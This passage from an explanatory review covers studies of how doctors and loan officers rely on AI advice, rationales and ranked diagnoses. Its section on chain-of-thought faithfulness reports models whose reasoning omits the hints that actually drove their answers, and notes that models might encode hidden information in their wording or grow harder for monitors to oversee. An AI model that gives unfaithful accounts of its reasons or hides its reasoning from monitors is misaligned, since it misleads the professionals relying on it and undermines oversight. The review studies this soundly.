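Spitzer and colleagues think it did. They argue that a doctor can compare each step with what they already know, accept the diagnosis if the steps are sound, and override it if they aren't. In LMU Munich's news article *Medical diagnoses* (2026), the corresponding author, Stefan Feuerriegel, advises people to ask AI systems for their reasoning as well as an answer.

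The results give no sign that doctors checked the steps of the rationale and acted on what they found. If they had, we would expect them to follow wrong diagnoses less often than doctors who saw the bare diagnosis, but the rates were similar (30% compared with 25–31%). We would also expect them to be warier when the steps contained mistakes, but they followed right diagnoses 94% of the time with a flawed rationale and 91% with a sound one. Doctors who saw the bare diagnosis did follow right answers less often when the few words of support were wrong (81%) than when they were correct (90%). These comparisons involve different cases, so they are only suggestive.

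The doctors' acceptance of good advice explains much more of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Doctors were also more likely to accept a right diagnosis when it came with steps. Multiplying the number of right diagnoses by the rate at which doctors accepted them gives an average of at least 14.5 correct answers from following GPT-4 in the step-by-step group and at most 13.5 in the diagnosis-only group. That difference of at least one case in 20, or 5 percentage points, is most of the 7.2-point advantage.

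If the rationale caused this drop in under-reliance, that is a benefit. But any persuasive text could have the same effect, which would be harmful if the model were usually wrong. GPT-4's one extra correct case may also be due to chance, because the researchers used only one output per case and format.

Spitzer and colleagues ran two analyses to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. The first was a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step rationale as with the bare diagnosis (1.1 to 2.5). This is the best evidence that the format made a difference, but it doesn't show that doctors caught errors, since accepting correct advice more often would produce the same result.

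The second analysis kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these cases, radiologists scored 78% without advice, 90% with the bare diagnosis, 94% with the step-by-step rationale and 96% with the ranked list. The step-by-step rationale no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis discards the cases where advice made the most difference. The analysis is also small, because the exact percentages fit a subset of eight cases. A stronger test would give every group the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and vary only the explanation.

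### Why the ranked list misled doctors most

When the first item on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their diagnosis 63–80% of the time, even though the list was supposed to encourage them to consider alternatives. GPT-4's first item was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was second on the list in three of them and missing in the other four. The third, fourth and fifth items were not right in any of the 20 cases.

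Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete. They cite 1978 research on *fault trees*, diagrams that break a problem down into its possible causes. That research suggests that people overlook causes missing from the diagram, and do so more when the diagram lists more causes. A single diagnosis looks less complete, because a doctor knows there must be other possibilities.

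This could explain why doctors didn't look beyond the list, but not why they preferred the first item to the second. The comments in the eye case suggest a reason. GPT-4 described carcinoma as the "best fit" and explained why each of the other four diagnoses was less likely. A doctor reading this could easily feel that someone had already considered the alternatives and ruled them out.

Some of the gap between formats may not be due to layout. The seven wrong diagnoses that came first in the list format were not the same mistakes as the four or five in the other formats, and some may have been more convincing. The radiologists also never recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so, as in the Spanish consultation trial, some who appeared to defer to it might have made the same mistake without it.

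Lists can still be useful. Doctors improved with Everett and colleagues' system, which also gave five ranked diagnoses. A team that tested GPT-4.1's lists on MRI cases, quoted by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, concluded that they help most when a reader is struggling to think of possibilities, and little in routine cases. Spitzer and colleagues say a list may be a better choice with more accurate models, which would put the wrong diagnosis first less often.

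### Adding a reasoning trace to a list

In a Chinese study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 28 doctors at one hospital, from those who had just finished residency to consultant blood specialists. Each doctor diagnosed five patients from real admission records, first unaided, then after seeing ten ranked diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading o1's analysis and reasoning trace. Unlike GPT-4, o1 works through a problem before answering, so its trace comes before the diagnosis.

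The list improved the doctors' scores, and the trace added no significant gain. The improvement came from the less experienced doctors, while the specialists didn't significantly improve. Before seeing the list, the less experienced doctors did significantly worse than the specialists, but afterwards the difference was no longer significant.

When o1's list left out the correct diagnosis, the odds that a doctor's answer would not improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. After the doctors read o1's reasoning trace, they were 54 times as high. Yu and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer. Both estimates are very imprecise, with confidence intervals running from about 6 or 7 to several thousand.

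The size of these figures also depends heavily on how the researchers defined improvement, which required the doctor to arrive at the correct diagnosis. If the model's list didn't include that diagnosis, a doctor who started out wrong would usually stay wrong, even if they ignored the model. The result therefore combines doctors who were misled with doctors who simply weren't helped. A trace that leads to ten wrong diagnoses is unlikely to point to the right one, and at most it could give the doctor reasons to distrust the list.

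The doctors rated the model's output as less useful when it was wrong. But they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone had spotted the error in time.

### When better writing makes advice harder to reject

*Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a Seoul study by RT Medical, supports the suspicion that a good rationale makes both right and wrong advice more persuasive. Ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and rationale. They randomly received either a system built on GPT-5, which was right in 76% of cases, or one built on GPT-4o, which was right in only 27%. Better-written rationales lowered readers' odds of rejecting a right suggestion by about a fifth and raised their odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. Readers with expertise in chest imaging were less likely to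 accept wrong suggestions.

Written explanations are not always the most helpful format, even when doctors resist the errors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions with an image classifier's prediction. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The written explanation justified a prediction that GPT-4V had not made.

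The doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the written explanation, about 8 points less than with the prediction alone, though that difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy in any format, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. But the doctors had named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases before seeing any advice, so they had few right answers to lose. Written explanations also helped by making doctors more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

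The same researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. A correct prediction with a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 21.1. Without an explanation, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and an incorrect one lowered it by 14.6.

### Marks on a brain scan

An explanation can also be a mark on the image, which a doctor can check by looking at that spot. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without advice, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy, especially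 on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

The study later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) covers that version and reports that the advice was right in 80% of cases. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times those without any advice (1.49 to 2.28). This figure combines the effects of the annotations and the prediction. The annotations didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because the readers stopped to check them.

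Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting right advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. The AI's 80% accuracy helps to explain this. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects one in ten of the right predictions loses four answers, the same number as a reader who accepts four in ten of the wrong ones. If the AI had been right only half the time, equal rates of the two mistakes would have reduced accuracy equally.

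Marks on an image can also make wrong advice more convincing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an X-ray study whose researchers warned that doctors may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of the image.

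## Whether a written rationale gives the model's real reasons

The radiologists who read GPT-4's rationales could compare each step with the scan, but they could not tell whether those steps had produced the diagnosis. Suppose a florist asks a bank for a £20,000 loan. A model estimates an 18% risk of default, above the bank's limit of 10%, and recommends refusal. Its written rationale is that the florist's income fell by a quarter last year. The fall is real and a sensible reason for caution, but most of the estimate came from a note elsewhere in the file that another lender had turned the florist down. The loan officer sees only the rationale and spends an afternoon finding out that roadworks outside the shop caused the fall. The model accepts this in its reply, but its estimate hardly changes because it was based mostly on the other lender's refusal.

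The officer's critique was sound, but it addressed a reason that had little effect on the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which make sense to the reader, and useful ones, which help the reader achieve something. The florist's rationale is plausible and everything in it is true, but it isn't faithful.

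### The planted-hint test

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its text, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. In the standard test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

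Suppose they do this with 200 questions. The answer stays the same in 140, moves to the hinted option in 50 and moves to some other option in 10. Only the 50 count towards the faithfulness rate, so if the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of them, the rate is 20/50, or 40%. But models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. Each question has two other options, and the 10 stray answers work out to about five for each, so perhaps five of the 50 moves to the hinted option were also chance. In those five, the model had no influence to report, so a fairer rate would be 20/45, or 44%.

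Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. This rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint, from 79% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, to 54% when it was attributed to the professor and 36% when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. The last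 two rates are the most worrying for professional work, because a file often contains a senior colleague's opinion or an earlier assessment.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the hints in that test were more explicit, that the criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and that the model itself may have changed. Within Young's data, the rate for the professor hint was 54% when an AI judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view, and 97% when any mention of that view counted. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented their answers as based on other reasons.

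A professional who reads only the final answer would learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 88% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Disputes and newer measurements

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can omit the hint and still report other steps that contributed to the answer. They took traces that had failed the hint test, replaced the text with an ellipsis and asked the model for the answer again. A trace passed if the answer changed, because its text must then have contributed to the original answer. In many settings more than 20% of the failed traces passed, and in one setting 60% did.

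They also sampled the same answers repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor hint came close to 90% for a small Google model but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's data tags. Their objection is fair, since leaving out one reason doesn't mean the rest of a trace is made up. But it doesn't much help a loan officer, who usually reads one trace and needs the reason it left out. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up mostly unseen, which would leave a reader no single bad step to find.

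Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted wrong answers mislead stronger models less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, avoided that problem by planting the user's preferences, such as a political leaning, before asking for advice on a contested question. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In all 15, the reasoning trace recorded the decision to tailor the answer less often when the preference appeared in retrieved material than when the same words appeared in the user's message. The trace also recorded that decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it.

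The florist's file is retrieved material of this kind. Gema and colleagues tried to close the gap in disclosure between retrieved material and user messages by instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The gap narrowed in seven models but widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing the influence of user messages.

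Outsiders have less evidence about the strongest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two failures that the hint test doesn't target. A model may need to write out steps to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation, or it may encode information in its word choice that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. Researchers can look for the first by altering the steps and for the second by rewording them, then checking whether performance drops. No leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

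The reported trends are mixed. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, though less in more powerful models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could oversee GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect this kind of oversight to become harder as models improve, partly because models can do more without writing anything down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example in which meaningless filler text raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on one task and from 72% to 82% on another.

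### What readers notice

People may miss even a visible fault in a rationale. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short social scenario, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and inserted one kind of error into the rest. Participants reported whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the system with similar cases.

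| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Contradictions were the easiest errors to catch, and loan officers in an experiment described later also spotted contradictory reasons. Missing steps were much harder to catch, and they matter most here because unfaithful rationales often leave something out. The florist's rationale, for example, contains no false sentence. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning that six models produced without tampering.

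Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a participant reported an error by about two-fifths compared with a neutral tone. They hardly changed trust or agreement, so a hospital or bank that surveyed its staff about trust would miss the effect. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. The researchers suspect that agreement discourages scrutiny, but people may also have disagreed because they spotted an error. The researchers asked participants outright whether the reasoning contained an error. Without that prompt, working professionals might catch fewer errors, although they know more about their own cases.

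A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants worked without AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, the human-AI teams performed worse. People also did worse at the task once the AI was gone, because they had learned false rules for telling the styles apart. The usual reliance scores would not capture this later harm, since they count accepting correct advice as a success. The task needed no prior knowledge, so the result may apply more to trainees than to experienced professionals.

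### Changing one fact

A professional can test a rationale without seeing inside the model by changing one fact in the file, running the case again in a new conversation, and checking whether the answer and the reasons change as the rationale implies. Each version needs several runs because answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose five runs on the florist's original file give estimates of 16–19%, with an average of 18%.

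| Change to the file | What the rationale implies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore last year's income to its earlier level | A clearly lower risk, perhaps approval | 17%, refuse; the new rationale cites thin profit margins |
| Delete the other lender's refusal | No change, since the rationale never mentions it | 8%, approve |

The first change removes the stated reason, but the recommendation stays the same and the model gives a new reason. The second removes the other lender's refusal, which the rationale never mentioned, and the recommendation reverses. The officer now knows to ask about that refusal. If the other lender refused because of a missing form, the officer can challenge something the recommendation depends on.

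Mayne and colleagues tested the same idea on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. For example, if two patients' files differ only in age and the model diagnoses heart disease in just one of them, the explanation should mention age. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other AI models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case in each pair, with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

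The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations were informative. But explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer were almost as informative. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 36% with the model's own explanations and 32% with the unrelated model's. So most of the benefit came from information that a well-informed outsider could have given.

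The explanations helped least with questions of value. The average score was 43% for diabetes cases and 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, hitting the men again. Across the models, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong.

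*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that human readers also predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions better after reading its explanations. When AI judges made the predictions, step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification written after the answer.

The check covers only the facts that someone thinks to change. If two facts are each enough for a refusal, removing either one changes nothing, and the officer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing both together would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. Some edits also create impossible cases, such as a patient whose test results no longer fit their diagnosis, and the model's answer to an incoherent file is weak evidence of how it judged the real one. Even a clear result shows only that a fact affects the answer,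 not how the model used it or whether it was right to. Using another lender's refusal might be justified, for example, if it predicts default well.

### Editing the reasoning steps

Some designers let the user change the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype called Hippo, which displays a model's reasoning trace as a branching tree of topics. The user can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any step, and Hippo pauses to ask for missing context. It then writes its response from the edited tree. Pointing at a sentence in the response highlights the related steps.

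Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a simpler editable display in a study of 16 people. Participants using Hippo reported feeling more in control, more aware of the model's assumptions and more confident in their final decisions. The tasks involved uncertain trade-offs, and these ratings don't show that the decisions were better. Greater confidence could be a drawback if Hippo's tree leaves out the model's real reasons for its answer.

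Editing a step is also a weaker test than editing the file. If the florist's loan officer deletes the step about falling income and the refusal stands, that suggests the step mattered little. But the other lender's refusal is still in the file and can influence the new response without appearing in the tree. The system that Vasileiou and colleagues propose partly solves this problem, because its fixed procedure uses only the listed arguments. However, an unlisted reason can still affect which arguments the language model drafts.

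## Doctors who follow wrong advice, and who is held responsible

A doctor who can't tell from a rationale that advice is wrong might still find out from how patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors. An AI system supposedly sorted patients into two types, and most of the doctors kept believing the sorting even though the treatment results were enough to show it was wrong.

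### A false label and 60 patients

Each doctor imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Sixty fictional patients appeared one at a time. The AI had labelled 30 of them "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". The doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

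The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues define true effectiveness as the difference between those rates, so the right answer was 50 for both types. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' average rating | True effectiveness |
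|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug (105 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Useful drug (105 doctors) | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug (118 doctors) | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the doctors withheld it from 44% of the "lowly sensitive" patients, who would have benefited as much as anyone. On average, they rated the drug almost exactly right for those patients but overrated it for the others. When the drug did nothing, they rated it far too highly for both types of patient.

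The ratings may have been near 70 because some doctors reported the recovery rate among treated patients, which was 70% in both experiments, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened without the drug. This could explain why a useless drug was rated so highly, but not why the two labels produced ratings about 20 points apart.

### Why the results did not correct the doctors

The doctors' own decisions shaped the evidence they saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. This gap arose because doctors had given the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, but a doctor who noticed only which type did better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, a doctor had to compare the two types among treated patients, and then among untreated patients.

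In the second experiment, the two types of patient recovered equally often, so a difference in recovery rates could not mislead the doctors. But the doctors left few patients untreated. A typical doctor gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Only the other six or seven gave the doctor a chance to see that patients recovered just as often without it. Vinas and colleagues connect this to research on *causal illusions*, in which people who often see a treatment followed by recovery come to believe that the treatment works. Doctors who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for them, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the treatment decisions or the belief came first.

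A doctor who trusts the label also has a good reason not to collect the missing evidence, because collecting it means withholding a drug from the patients the drug seems most likely to help.

The experiments were deliberately artificial. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and were not told how the AI worked or whether it had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label could be sensible in those conditions, especially for people trained to follow established protocols. But they argue that 60 results should still have changed the doctors' ratings of the drug.

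It is less clear that AI had much to do with these mistakes. No comparison group received the same labels from a human expert, and members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not present the labels as an AI's work. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable were no more swayed by its labels. The mistakes may come from a general tendency to trust categories.

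Feedback in a real hospital is usually slower and harder to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time had not recognised how poorly the model performed.

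### Wrong advice on slides and scans

Specialists looking at familiar images should be better able to reject bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate and marks showing the cells it had detected. The percentage matters because some genetic tests are reliable only when the sample contains enough tumour cells, and the threshold for the test the researchers had in mind is 25%.

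With the AI, the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for deciding which samples to test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates.

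This 7%, like the 8% in the trial by Everett and colleagues, is a share of all cases and not an over-reliance rate. Some of the 38 changes may also have had little to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different numbers, and no group repeated the task without AI help.

The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. They switched to a wrong answer equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 estimates each. With the countdown, their answers in those cases were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without it. They also gave more weight to the AI's number, almost as much as to their own. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but they acknowledge that averaging two independent estimates is often a good policy. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's number when it was wrong, though less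 strongly.

An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger effect. The researchers had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and planted errors in 12 of the next 40. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The study shows that a run of good advice can leave even experts open to bad advice, but it cannot show how often this happens in a clinic. Systems in clinical use make far fewer errors, and no patient depended on these ratings.

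Other studies suggest that experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded to an AI's false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times. In the dermatology trial by Xu and colleagues, wrong predictions hardly affected primary care doctors, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that these doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

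Doctors can also miss a problem because an AI failed to flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. When the AI doesn't mark a spot, the reader has no rationale to criticise and nothing to prompt a second look.

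Training does not reliably stop doctors from following wrong advice. The same review covers a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Skill after months of AI use

Doctors who get used to an AI pointing things out may become worse at finding them alone. The best-known evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the video during the examination, and their doctors then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unassisted examinations from the three months before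 the system arrived with those from the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

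The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall in detection. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it was unclear how patients were selected for the later group. The fall is harder to dismiss because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

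A larger Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
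|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a small lasting decline, but not with one as large as the fall in the Polish study. However, the two studies measured different things, since many adenomas are smaller than 5 mm.

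Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, so they may have been relying on it even when it wasn't there. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A loss of skill that disappears once doctors stop using AI would still matter in a hospital where the system is sometimes unavailable. The Norwegian trial also ran for more than three years. The less experienced doctors would probably have improved in that time anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

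Both systems only draw attention to a place on the screen. Neither study shows what happens to a doctor's reasoning after months of reading a language model's diagnoses.

### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the radiologists' society, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. Liu and Wu tested a similar idea in a Chinese trial in late 2025 and early 2026, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They gave 96 doctors ten written cases each. The doctors diagnosed each case, then read a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, and could revise their first answer if the two diagnoses differed.

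The four groups differed in what the researchers told them about responsibility. One had full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third, the "dynamic" group, received reminders about responsibility when doctor and model disagreed. The control group received none of these instructions.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0–1) |
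|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. Sharing responsibility left them badly overconfident or underconfident. It may also have made them less accurate, but the drop in accuracy compared with the control group was not statistically significant. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points, with a confidence interval from 4.3 to 20.7.

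This result is encouraging for anyone who wants doctors to examine disagreements, but the study needs to be repeated. Each group had only 24 doctors. The sharing and reminder groups began with similar accuracy and changed their answers about equally often, yet they finished 22 points apart. Liu and Wu suspect that shared responsibility made doctors less careful, but they did not measure this. They also did not report separate results for right and wrong advice, so readers cannot tell whether the reminders helped doctors reject errors or accept corrections. They filed their plan before collecting data but officially registered the trial only afterwards. The journal's editor advised readers to assess the trial's claims carefully.

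### How the law can reward agreement

The doctors in that trial faced no lawsuits, but in practice a doctor who overrides an AI may have to defend the decision to a jury. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes a study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues in which mock jurors judged two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered permanent damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did when the AI had missed it too.

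Those percentages overstate the effect of the disagreement, because many jurors would side with an injured patient anyway. But a radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI is still safer in court than one who makes it alone.

Suppose an AI marks a small spot on a lung scan, and the radiologist thinks there is a 1% chance of cancer. The hospital considers one missed cancer as bad as 50 needless follow-up scans. As with the bank's cut-off for loans, this means a follow-up is worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2%, so the radiologist should override the AI. In 100 such cases, overriding it spares 99 people a needless scan and misses one cancer.

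The patient with the missed cancer can sue, and the AI's warning will be in the file. The other 99 will probably never know that the radiologist spared them an unnecessary scan. If the fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer three times as bad for the radiologist, their personal cut-off falls to 1/151, or 0.7%, and they order all 100 scans even though they still disagree with the AI.

The same pressure could discourage a doctor from questioning an AI that finds nothing wrong, since its agreement offers some protection if both have missed something. But this protection is limited: *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. The review also calls it an untested hypothesis that AI leads doctors to order more defensive tests. The mock trials measured jurors' reactions, and doctors may respond to legal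 risk differently from the radiologist in this example.

Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they have time to do it. Writing down why they overrode the AI each time might help for similar reasons. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

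In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would be fairer to a doctor who reasonably relied on a faulty product. But if it protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who reasonably rejected advice, it would make following AI advice even safer for doctors than rejecting it.

### What European law asks of human oversight

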